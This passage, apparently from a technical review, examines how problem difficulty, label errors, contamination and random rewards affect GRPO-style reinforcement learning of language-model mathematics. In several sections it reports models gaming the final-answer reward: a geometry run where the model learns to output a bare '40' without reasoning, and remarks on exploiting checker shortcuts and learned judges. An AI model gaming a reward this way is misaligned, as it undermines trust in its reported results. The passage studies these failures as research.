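| Random | +29.5 (19.0%) | +34.9 (18.4%) | +36.2 (21.5%) |
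| Hardest | +34.2 (34.1%) | +39.4 (29.5%) | +37.3 (40.2%) |

The shares in brackets explain much of the ranking. Qwen3-4B got a reward signal on about 37 of its 1,000 steps with the easiest problems and on about 341 with the hardest. Across all models and subsets, the share of mixed groups accounts for 66% of the variation in the gains. But the random tenth beat the median tenth for all three models, even though it had slightly fewer mixed groups.

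Training on the hardest tenth of the problems beat training on a random tenth by 4.7 points for Qwen3-4B, 4.6 for Qwen3-14B and 1.1 for Phi-4. The GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, so the standard error of such a difference is about 1.4 points for models that score near 85%. Both Qwen gaps are more than three times that, but the Phi-4 gap is smaller than one standard error. This standard error reflects only the choice of test problems. Pikus and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

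The hardest tenth also came first on a second task, Tracking Shuffled Objects, in which the model follows seven objects through a series of swaps. It beat the random tenth by 15.2, 9.9 and 4.0 points. The rest of the order changed. The easiest tenth, which came last for every model on GSM8K, came second here for Qwen3-4B and Phi-4. The experiment was small, with 125 training problems and 125 test problems. A tenth of the training set is 12 problems, and the model trained on each of them more than 80 times.

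In another experiment, they split 1,000 GSM8K problems by whether the model's success rate was below or above 25%, then trained on equal-sized subsets of each group. Training on the harder problems gave test accuracies of 84% to 92%, compared with 68% to 78% for the easier ones. The gaps of 14 to 16 points are too large to be explained by chance in the test sample, so the advantage of training on problems the model usually fails is well supported in this experiment.

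The evidence is much weaker that training on hard problems also helps with much harder ones. It comes from pass@8 for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025-I, which has 15 problems. The base model and the versions trained on easy and random problems each solved five. The version trained on median-difficulty problems solved four, and the one trained on hard problems solved six. The lead that the paper calls a meaningful gain is one problem, and one lucky rollout among the eight attempts is enough to produce it.

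### What the models may have learned on GSM8K

Gains of 30 to 40 points on grade-school arithmetic are suspiciously large for models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. In the experiment with 1,000 problems, 34% to 41% of the problems had success rates below 25% before training. *VeriGate* (2026) trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. After one pass through the data, every sampled attempt still failed on only 280 GSM8K problems, compared with 2,969 on MATH. Although the two measures were taken at different stages, the contrast suggests that most failures on GSM8K disappear quickly.

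Some of those failures may have little to do with arithmetic, since a model that can do the sum still fails if it puts its answer in the wrong place or runs out of tokens. Much of the gain in Nie and colleagues' GSM8K runs probably came from correcting such habits. If the same happened here, the model would learn little from the easiest tenth because it already answers those problems in the required form.

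Results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started from a much lower score, fit this explanation. It gained 36.5 points from training on the easiest tenth of problems and 40.3 from the hardest tenth, although the easiest gave mixed groups on only 21% of steps and the hardest on 55%. About 200 informative steps on the easiest problems were enough for nine-tenths of the gain from the hardest. That would make sense if the model mostly learned something that any problem could teach, such as the answer format, but this is a guess because Pikus and colleagues did not separate formatting errors from mathematical ones.

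### Leaving out the problems that people find hard

In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) used MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels to compare GRPO training on levels 1 to 3 with GRPO training on all five. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which they first fine-tuned briefly on worked solutions. The problems covered algebra, geometry, number theory, and counting and probability. Training on levels 1 to 3 took only about 45% as many steps as training on all five.

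| Model size | Accuracy after levels 1–3 | Accuracy after levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 18.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 38.4% | 36.6% |
| 3 billion | 46.9% | 47.0% |

The test set had 2,680 problems, which puts the standard error of these differences at 1.1 to 1.4 points. Only the smallest model's gap is clearly larger than that, and there is no sign of repeated runs. The results support the claim that the harder levels added nothing, but they are weaker evidence that those levels hurt performance.

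To help separate the effect of difficulty from that of dataset size, Yadav and colleagues also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a random sample from all five levels, the same size as the easier set. It did worse than the model trained on all the problems. So for a fixed number of problems, this model learned more from the lower levels than from a mix of all five.

Yadav and colleagues explain this with a "capacity boundary", a limit on the reasoning that a small network can represent. Their results leave room for doubt. On level 4 problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 29.0% across the four subjects after the easier training and 24.9% after the full training. Most of that gap comes from geometry, where accuracy was 23.2% against 12.0%. After the easier training, the 3-billion-parameter model did better on level 4 algebra but slightly worse in the other three subjects.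 A general limit on reasoning should produce a more regular pattern. When the researchers updated all the parameters of the smallest model instead of a small added set, the two training sets gave similar accuracy, so the damage from harder problems mostly disappeared.

The weaker scores may also come from the reward, which was not the usual 0 or 1. At level 5, a correct answer received 8.0, a wrong answer −2.3, and an attempt with no readable answer −6.0. Suppose all four rollouts on a level 5 problem fail, three with a wrong answer and one with no readable answer. A 0-or-1 reward would give no training signal for this group. With this reward, ignoring the small formatting terms, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.58, so training makes it more likely. Hard problems would then teach the model to give readable answers even when they are wrong. Nobody has tested whether this caused the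 weaker scores, but the unusual reward makes it hard to apply the result to ordinary RLVR.

The scheme also gives a larger reward for correct answers at higher levels, to strengthen the signal from hard problems. This has little effect in standard GRPO because all rollouts in a group belong to the same problem, so dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels the extra reward whenever the group contains only correct answers and readable wrong ones.

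The same paper reports that models trained on GSM8K scored higher on MATH problems with numerical answers than models trained on MATH. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 44.6% after training on GSM8K and about 39% after training on either MATH set, and the 3-billion-parameter model reached 54.1% against 50% to 51%. GSM8K's easier problems may not be the cause, because the GSM8K runs also used twice as many passes through the data, a learning rate more than three times as high and a KL penalty a quarter as large, any of which could have produced the gap.

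### What each study calls hard

| Study | Problems it calls hard | Source of the problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | No success in eight attempts by the base model | MATH | Weakest training set for both Qwen models |
| Pikus and colleagues | Lowest tenth by success rate over five or ten attempts | GSM8K and Tracking Shuffled Objects | Best tenth for every model |
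| Yadav and colleagues | Levels 4 and 5, as graded for people | Four subjects in MATH | No gain from adding them to levels 1–3 |

In the two studies that sort by success rate, "the hardest tenth" is probably not a much milder criterion than "no success in eight", so this difference is unlikely to explain their conflicting results. In the GSM8K experiment with 1,000 problems, more than a third had a success rate below 25%, which with five samples means at most one success. The hardest tenth therefore probably consists largely of problems with no success in five attempts. Five failures are weaker evidence of difficulty than eight, but the studies differ more in what happened during training. On the hardest tenth of GSM8K, 30% to 40% of the steps had mixed rewards, so the models were soon solving many of these problems. Hard@8 problems in MATH demand more mathematics, and the poor scores after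 training on them suggest that successes stayed rare.

"Easy" also covers very different problems. The starting rewards in the difficulty study's one-problem runs showed that the model still gets many easy@8 problems wrong often enough to produce mixed groups, so it can still learn from them. The easiest tenth of GSM8K gave mixed rewards on only 4% to 8% of steps for the Qwen3 models and Phi-4. Accordingly, training on easy@8 improved the Qwen2.5-Math models by 2.7 and 6.9 points, while training on the easiest GSM8K problems barely helped Qwen3-4B.

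A training set helps when it keeps producing mixed groups, in which some attempts succeed and others fail, and this explains both rankings. In MATH, this favours problems the model sometimes solves, while in GSM8K it favours the hardest tenth, because the models quickly master most of the material. Bae and colleagues' filter is consistent with this, as it worked best when it kept problems with current success rates of roughly 30% to 70%. How many mixed groups a problem will give depends on how fast the model improves, so a difficulty label assigned before training is only a forecast.

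Human-assigned levels are a poor guide to how often a model will solve a problem. After training on all five levels, the 3-billion-parameter model in Yadav and colleagues' study solved 36.5% of level 5 algebra problems but only 7.6% of level 5 geometry problems. It solved 51.6% of level 4 algebra problems, which is close to the rate at which the training signal is strongest. Leaving out levels 4 and 5 therefore removes some problems the model rarely solves and others of suitable difficulty, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

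Difficulty labels based on a few rollouts can be unstable. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) finds that the set of supposedly unlearnable hard problems is much less stable than the name suggests, and treats the number of rollouts used for labelling as part of the experiment's design. *VeriGate* avoids some of this instability by sorting problems after one pass of training, which removes those the model fails only because it has not yet learned the format. The remaining hard problems should be closer to what most people mean by hard, which is that the mathematics is beyond the model.

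### Programming problems and larger models

Results for programming are similar. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B Base on 3,036 questions that were all easy, all medium or all hard, and compared these runs with a mixture of 1,012 of each. Using sets of equal size avoids the main weakness of the MATH experiment. Easy questions produced quick early gains, which the authors suspect reflect overfitting to simple problem types. The model trained on hard questions did about as well as the others on mathematics tests but worse on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems. The authors recommend questions that are not trivial but still earn rewards often enough for the model to learn from them.

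*Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) provides stronger evidence for training on hard problems. It compares MicroCoder, a collection of recent and difficult programming problems, with an older collection called DeepCoder. Models trained on MicroCoder earned lower rewards during training but scored higher on tests. The largest relative gains, 20.7% to 22.0%, came on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench and the contest site AtCoder. MicroCoder is newer as well as harder, so difficulty may not explain all of the improvement. Those gains also come from runs with DAPO, which in its published form discards groups of answers that are all wrong, so the result supports training on hard problems that the model can sometimes solve.

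Developers who train models for use have reached similar conclusions. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering by pass rate to keep hard problems the model has not yet mastered, and repeating the filtering as the model improves. When learning stalled, the team could usually trace it to problems that were too easy, problems that were effectively impossible with the number of rollouts available, or faults in the data or the checker that made a shortcut easier than reasoning. The team drew these conclusions from experience without a controlled comparison, but over a whole training programme rather than a single small run.

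The largest models in these subset comparisons have 14 billion parameters. Yadav and colleagues expect their result to reverse above 70 billion, where a model would have the capacity to learn from harder problems. None of these experiments tests whether a model that large would learn more from problems it rarely solves than the small models learned from hard problems.

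## What a reward for the final answer alone cannot see

Because the reward in RLVR depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a valid derivation. This does little harm on problems the model often solves, where most correct answers come from valid reasoning, but it can do a lot of harm on hard ones.

Suppose a model guesses the right answer without valid reasoning on 2% of its attempts at any problem. About one correct rollout in 41 is a guess on a problem it also solves properly 80% of the time, but four in five are guesses on a problem it solves properly only 0.5% of the time. Correct guesses and valid derivations on the same problem get the same advantage, so training on the harder problem mostly reinforces guessing. It does so strongly, because rare successes get the largest advantages.

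Short answers get a further boost because the GRPO objective averages each rollout's contribution over its tokens. Each token of a correct ten-token answer therefore carries fifty times the weight of a token in a 500-token derivation with the same advantage.

### Training on a single problem

Training on one problem at a time shows the effect of each problem separately. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) filled each batch with 128 copies of a single problem and sampled eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 per step, for up to 2,000 steps. Training on the best problem they found raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average over six tests from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on all 1,209 problems they had chosen it from gave almost the same scores, 73.6% and 35.9%.

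The problem examined most closely is about wind pressure on a sail, which is proportional to the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed. The correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, or about 12.70, but the stored answer is 12.8. Before training, 57.8% of 128 attempts gave 12.7 or 12.70, and 6.3% gave 12.8. If the checker accepts only 12.8, sorting problems by eight attempts each would label this one hard@8 about six times in ten, although the model can nearly always do the mathematics up to the last step.

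Within 100 steps almost every attempt earned the reward, so the model had learned to give the slightly wrong answer. This did no visible harm elsewhere. Wang and colleagues then changed the stored answer to see how much its accuracy matters:

| Stored answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (original) | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 12.7 (correct) | 73.4 | 17.9 |
| 4 (wrong, but the model sometimes gives it) | 57.0 | 9.2 |
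| 929725 (wrong, and the model never gives it) | 64.4 | 9.6 |

The model never earns a reward for 929725, so correctness can't explain its improvement from 36.0. The runs also included a small bonus for higher entropy, and training with that bonus alone reached 63.4 on MATH-500. The model can learn to produce the answer 4, but only by making a mistake. Rewarding that wrong answer led to a score 7.4 points lower than training with 929725, which never earned a reward. Each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on that test, which raises all the scores but is unlikely to explain a gap this large on its own.

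Most of the improvement from training on a single problem has little to do with the problem's mathematics. When Wang and colleagues rewarded any rollout with a readable final answer, right or wrong, training on the wind problem still raised the model's MATH-500 score to 65.4. Rewarding the stored answer raised it to 72.8, so rewarding any readable answer produced four-fifths as much improvement. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH-500 solutions contained a boxed answer, and as many as 40% ended in repeated text.

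Other results fit this explanation:

- Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions, rose only from 73.4 to 74.6 after training on the wind problem.
- Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose solutions rarely ended in repetition, rose from 40.8 to 45.8.
- The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math rose from 51.0 to 75.4 with no training at all, when the prompt included the wind problem and a solution the model had written itself. Training on the problem brought it to 79.2.

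Format explains only part of the improvement. By step 60 of the wind run, 97% of MATH-500 solutions had a boxed answer and accuracy was 69.8%. Accuracy then rose to 74.0% by step 1,860 without any further increase in boxed answers. Simplifying the training problem to "calculate the cube root of 2,048" removed most of the benefit beyond format. Training on the simplified problem gave an average of 30.0 over the six tests, compared with 35.0 for the full problem and 28.7 for a format reward on the larger set. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) also finds that the choice of problem matters. Training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and a synthetic problem combining several subjects did better than any natural one.

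A group in which every rollout is correct gives no training signal, so the later gains need an explanation. Wang and colleagues point to the entropy bonus, which keeps the model's attempts varied enough that some occasionally fail. A rare failure gets a large negative advantage, so training still penalises new ways of writing that lead to a wrong answer.

By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the wind problem mixed the right calculation with nonsense in several languages, but they still earned full reward because the reward depended only on the final answer. Its solutions to the test problems stayed readable and accurate, so bad text in a rewarded rollout doesn't always spread to other problems.

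### Thirty problems, one at a time

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* used the same method for its thirty single-problem runs, ten in each difficulty class. These are the MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Training problem | Reward at the start | Average score | Range over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.0 | – |
| easy@8 | 0.70 to 0.88 | 66.3 | 65.0 to 68.6 |
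| medium@8 | 0.59 to 0.81 | 67.3 | 64.6 to 72.0 |
| hard@8 | 0.00 to 0.43 | 63.5 | 48.0 to 71.4 |

The averages are weak evidence. Medium problems lead easy ones by one point, which is about 1.4 standard errors judging by the spread between runs, and the starting rewards of the two classes overlap. The average for hard problems is low because of one run that ended at 48.0. The other nine average 65.2, above the untrained model's score.

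The ten hard problems also have little in common. On three of them, the model never earned a measurable reward, so those runs can't be used to judge the effect of training on hard problems that are rewarded. The three resulting models should hardly have changed, so their scores give a rough measure of noise. They ranged from 62.8 to 64.0 on MATH-500, and one model solved three AIME problems where the untrained model had solved one. Training on another "hard" problem, which started with a reward of 0.43, gave an average of 39.8 over five tests. This was the best average of all thirty runs and higher than the 37.6 from training on the full MATH set.

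The final training reward does not show which hard problems made the model worse on MATH-500. Seven hard problems earned rewards, and all seven runs ended with a reward between 0.98 and 1.00 on the training problem. Four of these runs raised the MATH-500 score and three lowered it, to 61.8, 59.2 and 48.0. No easy problem lowered the score below 65.0.

### A geometry problem answered with a bare 40

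One harmful hard problem shows how a shortcut can replace reasoning. It is a geometry problem with two parallel lines, an angle of 130° and a right angle, and the answer is 40. The rewarded rollout contained only a boxed 40, with no reasoning. The model could have got the number by subtracting 90 from 130, without working out how the lines relate.

Training on this problem shortened the model's average response from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 over 58 steps, with most of the drop in the first 20. The model had learned to skip reasoning on problems where it needed it, and its accuracy later fell from 65.0% to 48.4% on MATH-500, from 39.8% to 25.3% on AMC and from 30.7% to 21.9% on OlympiadBench.

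Weighting by length probably made this collapse faster, since a bare answer's whole advantage falls on a few tokens. The low success rate probably also contributed, because longer attempts seldom earned a reward that could offset the bare answer's. But on the wind problem, the model already had a sound method for everything except the last step, so the rewarded rollouts contained reasoning worth keeping.

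Training on a single problem exaggerates the danger. With the paper's usual batch size, 58 steps give the model about 59,000 attempts at one problem, compared with about eight in one pass through the full training set. In ordinary training, the model would also be penalised for wrong bare guesses on other problems. Training on the whole hard@8 set left the same model's MATH-500 score at 64.0, with no sign of a similar collapse. The geometry run shows that a final-answer reward can teach a model to stop reasoning, but not how often this happens in practice.

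*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on errors in RLVR's checking programs, notes that a model can't learn to exploit a shortcut if it is too weak to ever sample it. The review also notes that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking in a setting where Qwen models of similar size did not.

### Problems with wrong labels

A stored answer can be wrong, and then rollouts are rewarded for matching it. In one example from the appendix of the difficulty study, Henry takes nine pills a day for 14 days. Four of them cost \$1.50 each, and the other five each cost \$5.50 more. The question asks for his total spending. One day's pills cost \$41, so the correct answer is \$574, which the model gave, but the stored answer is 41. If seven rollouts in a group give 574 and one leaves out the 14 days and gives 41, that one gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38.

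The paper presents this as one of six additional harmful hard problems. In at least three of the others, the model's mathematics isn't clearly at fault either:

- The model answered 18.00 where the stored answer was 18.
- Asked how many rabbits and weasels would be left, it gave 64 weasels and 32 rabbits, but the stored answer was the total, 96.
- Asked for a student's total marks, it took "1/10 less in Maths" to mean less than in Arts, which fits the rest of the question and gives 530. The stored answer of 296 requires comparing Maths with Music.

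In a fifth example, the model wrote a correct program for a subtraction but then made up the program's output, giving 14 instead of 526. All six examples are grade-school word problems, but the paper describes its training data as the competition problems in MATH, so the examples may not represent the hard problems in its main experiments.

Sorting problems by success rate concentrates those with wrong labels in the hard class, because a model that always solves such a problem correctly has a measured success rate of zero on it. If 1% of the 7,500 MATH training problems had wrong labels, those 75 problems could make up a tenth of a hard@8 set of 750. Part of the harm attributed to difficulty could therefore come from bad labels, and no experiment here separates the two.

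Random label errors do surprisingly little damage. When Wang and colleagues gave 60% of their 1,209 problems wrong answers, the average over six tests fell only from 35.9 to 34.6. With 90% wrong, it fell to 31.2, below the 35.0 from training on the wind problem alone. They made the wrong answers by shifting the correct ones by random amounts. The model would seldom have produced most of these answers, so the affected groups probably gave no signal. The pills label is more dangerous because it matches a mistake the model is likely to make.

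### Improvement under random rewards

In 2025, *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues tested an extreme case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that ignored the answer. *Checking the Checkers* reports that random rewards raised MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of open models, improved little or got worse. Even on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

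Random rewards can make a model's usual choices more frequent over many updates because of the clip function in GRPO. If a coin flip decides each reward, a rollout is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, whatever it contains, so without clipping the rewards shouldn't teach the model anything on average. But with the common clip limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper bound of 1.2 times its old probability, so clipping limits only the updates that lower its probability.

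Shao and colleagues proposed that clipped updates under random rewards strengthen Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Others doubt that the effect is large enough to explain the model's gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that these updates mainly change entropy and don't supply a useful signal. *Checking the Checkers* cites work reporting gains on models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that a strong model may improve under random rewards for reasons unrelated to Qwen's training data.

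### Test problems in the training data

Another explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the tests. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and counted how often they completed the wording exactly:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
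| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, often without having seen what the question was, which a model can't do by reasoning. The zeros on the newer tests rule out a general skill at guessing how mathematics problems end. Together, these results are strong evidence that its pretraining data contained many of the older test problems.

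Memorisation is a less certain explanation for the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced unstable training with no reliable gain, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. They conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from random rewards. But their problems are also of a different kind from competition problems. They are long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592, and a habit that helps with competition problems might not help with these.

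Part of the gain is also an artefact of a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained model does much better without the official chat template, which wraps the problem in the markers of a conversation. Much of the apparent improvement from training only raises the model to the score it could already reach without the template. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes the gains to particular layers in the network that switch the model towards memorised answers.

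### What this does to results on Qwen2.5-Math

Different papers start the same untrained model at very different scores on MATH-500:

| Source | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 36.0 | 51.0 |
| *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* | 51.7 | – |
| *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* | 64.0 or 65.0 | 68.8 |

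The scores after training are much closer together than the scores before it. Training the smaller model on the full MATH set raised its score from 36.0 to 75.4 in Wang and colleagues' experiment and from 65.0 to 70.0 in the difficulty study. Wang and colleagues trained for far longer and reported the best checkpoint, but most of the difference between the gains of 39 and 5 points comes from the starting scores. Their model needed training with a format reward to reach about 65, where the difficulty study's model began.

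A large gain on Qwen2.5-Math is therefore poor evidence of better reasoning unless the untrained model was given a suitable prompt and had not already seen the test. The single-problem runs in the difficulty study are more informative because they started from a higher score. In those runs, training on one easy or medium problem raised the MATH-500 score by only two or three points.

Comparisons between training sets are less vulnerable to contamination, because every run starts from the same model with the same memorised problems. One training set could still restore access to memorised answers better than another. Three of the five tests in the difficulty study show contamination, but Minerva does not, and the 7-billion-parameter model's largest gap between full and hard@8 training was on Minerva. The disadvantage of hard@8 is therefore not limited to tests the model had seen.

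The Minerva gap could still reflect something simpler than reasoning. In the single-problem runs, training on any problem that earned rewards raised the smaller model's Minerva score from 16.2 to at least 21.7, even in the run that ended at 48.0 on MATH-500. Training on the three problems that never earned a reward left the score between 16.5 and 18.4. The model may have learned something from any rewarded problem, such as how to present its answer, that it couldn't learn from a set where rewards were rare.

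Contamination also affects the measurement of difficulty. The MATH training problems are as public as the test problems, so Qwen2.5-Math was probably trained on many of them too. A problem can count as easy because the model has memorized its answer, and an answer of 40 given without any working may be memorized rather than guessed. Repeating the experiments on models from other families would help, but the only such model in the difficulty study, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, learned little from any training set.

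### Rewarding the steps

The obvious remedy is to score the reasoning as well as the answer. A step-level reward, or process reward, scores each step of a solution, so training can discourage faulty steps in a solution that reaches the correct answer and preserve sound steps in one that doesn't. Yu and colleagues' language-model judge found steps of both kinds.

A person or a model has to judge the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* trained a model to do this using human labels, which are expensive. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cost of step labels by training the scoring model only on whether final answers were correct. The scoring model therefore learns from the same incomplete information, and a bare 40 still counts as a success in its training data.

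A learned judge also makes mistakes that the model can exploit. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 lists process rewards among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge automatically whether a step was correct, and it warned that a model-based judge leads to reward hacking. A program that compares final answers has other faults, but persuasive reasoning doesn't affect its result.

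*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tries a different source of step-level information, the network's internal activations. Its method, Reasoning Feature-Guided Optimization (RFGO), uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out features associated with reasoning. For each sentence $k$ in a rollout, it measures how far the average activations of these features have moved from those of the starting model. Subtracting the rollout's average movement gives $\tilde D_k$. Every token in the sentence then gets the weight

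$$w=\mathrm{clip}\left(\exp\Big(b\sum_{r=k}^{K}\gamma^{\,r-k}\tilde D_r\Big),\,0.8,\,1.2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of sentences, $b$ sets the strength of the effect and $\gamma$ gives less influence to sentences further ahead. The method multiplies the usual update for each token by this weight. Tokens that precede unusually large changes in the reasoning features therefore count for more.

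The weights don't prevent RFGO from rewarding an answer given without reasoning. They are always positive, so training still makes a token more or less likely depending on the final answer, and they change the size of the update by at most 20%. A one-sentence rollout has no other sentences to differ from, so its $\tilde D$ is zero and its weight is exactly 1. RFGO would therefore reinforce a bare 40 without any reduction. The formula also measures how much the features changed, and a large change can accompany a bad step as well as a good one.

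The second part of RFGO applies only when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward. It ranks them by how strongly the reasoning features are active. According to the paper, this activity is only a proxy for valid reasoning, and ranking by it could reward text that merely looks like reasoning. RFGO therefore keeps the checker's reward in groups with differing rewards.

The results are too close to show a benefit. RFGO averaged 38.4 over the five tests, while ordinary training on the full set averaged 36.7 in the same table and 37.6 in another. RFGO's lead in the first comparison comes entirely from solving three more AMC problems and two more AIME problems. It scored slightly lower on the other three tests, which are much larger.

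Monitoring response length is an easier safeguard. In the geometry run, responses got shorter before accuracy fell, so a trainer could have stopped the run or removed the problem in time. This would detect a model that stops reasoning, but not one that learns to leave out the 14 days in the pills problem, because the wrong solution is almost as long as the correct one.

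## Hard problems that are rewarded but never learned

Models often fail to improve on hard problems that they sometimes solve and are rewarded for. In the unlearnability study by Chen and colleagues, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, roughly half of the hard problems that earned rewards still had a success rate below 10% at the end of training. This is surprising because a correct rollout on a hard problem gets a large advantage, so a model that solves a problem once in twenty attempts should soon solve it more often. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to how the network represents these problems. A later replication confirmed that models learn them unusually slowly but weakened the evidence for that explanation.

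### Problems that stay below 10%

Chen and colleagues call a problem hard if its success rate starts below 10%. When validation accuracy levels off, they estimate the success rate from 32 rollouts. A hard problem is learnable if its rate has passed 10% by then, and unlearnable if its rate is still below 10% even though it earned at least one reward during training.

Each model was trained three times, using GRPO with dynamic sampling. A problem counted as learnable or unlearnable only if it got the same label in all three runs. Any problem that went without a reward for at least one whole run was put in the last column.

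| Model and training problems | Unlearnable | Learnable | No reward in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH levels 1–4 | 30.2% | 25.6% | 23.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH levels 3–5 | 21.9% | 31.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, DeepScaleR (40,000 mathematics problems) | 16.7% | 14.2% | 47.2% |

The percentages are shares of the hard problems. The remaining 9% to 22% in each row were presumably learnable in some runs and unlearnable in others.

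The 10% threshold is arbitrary. A problem whose solve rate rises from 1% to 9% counts as unlearnable, while one that rises from 9% to 11% counts as learnable. Chen and colleagues use it as a working definition and accept that some problems will fall near the boundary.

### Explanations that failed

Chen and colleagues tested whether some problems are never learned because correct rollouts are too rare. They drew 32 rollouts per problem and kept one correct and seven wrong ones, so every problem in an update had the same mix. When all 32 were wrong, they used a correct rollout from earlier in training, reusing each one at most twice. The learnable problems improved more slowly than before, but the gap between them and the unlearnable ones remained.

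Stronger versions of the test gave the same result. Training the 0.5-billion-parameter model only on unlearnable problems, with groups of 64 rollouts, barely raised its reward even after many passes. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model, without reinforcement learning, on 800 correct solutions written by Qwen2.5-7B: 200 for unlearnable problems, 200 for learnable ones and 400 for easy ones. The model improved on the easy and learnable problems but not on the unlearnable ones. This is the strongest of these results, because the model no longer depended on its own faulty solutions. However, only the final answers of the larger model's solutions had been checked, so some of those solutions may also have contained faulty reasoning.

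GRPO's clipping and KL penalty don't seem to explain why these problems aren't learned. They might cancel most of the effect of correct rollouts if those rollouts were very improbable, but correct rollouts on unlearnable problems were about as probable under the starting model as those on other problems. Clipping also affected all groups equally, and raising the upper clip limit or removing the KL penalty didn't help.

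Another possible explanation is that correct and wrong rollouts share so many tokens that their updates cancel out. Chen and colleagues compared the directions of the two updates on each problem. At the start of training, the directions were closely aligned on all hard problems. They stayed aligned on unlearnable problems but later became opposed on learnable ones, as they are on easy problems. The updates therefore conflicted on the problems the model learned, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

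*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* reran the 0.5-billion-parameter experiment and tested two further explanations for why unlearnable problems improve slowly: that dividing by the standard deviation shrinks their updates, and that they enter fewer updates. The division scales their updates up by about 17% more than those on easy problems. Unlearnable problems do enter fewer updates, because more of their groups have zero variance. They contributed to an average of 2.1 training steps per run, compared with 3.1 for learnable problems and 5.3 for easy ones. But 35 of the 156 unlearnable problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly.

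### Comparing the changes that problems ask for

Chen and colleagues then compared the parameter changes that different problems ask for. They took 100 problems from each group, sampled 1,000 rollouts per problem from the untrained model and kept the correct ones. If $C_a$ is the set of correct rollouts on problem $a$, the problem's gradient is, up to a positive factor,

$$g_a=\frac{1}{|C_a|}\sum_{i\in C_a}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q_a,o_{i,<t}).$$

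This averages over the tokens in each rollout and then over the rollouts. The gradient similarity of two problems is the cosine of the angle between their gradients:

$$\mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{g_a\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}.$$

A value of 1 means that training on either problem changes the model in the same way. At 0, a small update for one problem barely changes the probability of correct rollouts on the other, and below 0 it lowers that probability.

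Even the smallest model's full gradient has about half a billion entries. To save computation, Chen and colleagues attached a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra parameters) with fixed random values and calculated gradients only for those parameters. On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the similarities between these gradients correlated highly with those from the full network.

Gradients from different easy problems were very similar, with cosine similarities above 0.7 for the Qwen model. Gradients from unlearnable problems were much less similar to those from other groups and to one another, so these problems don't all require the same missing skill. The difference remained after 50 training steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same order, but with lower similarities, mostly below 0.6 even for easy problems.

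This is consistent with the failure to learn, because progress on other training problems won't carry over to an unlearnable problem that shares little with them.

### Correct answers from incoherent reasoning

Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini to score the reasoning in rollouts that reached the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 5. The reasoning scored highest on easy problems and lowest on unlearnable ones. During training, it improved substantially on learnable problems but stayed poor on many unlearnable ones.

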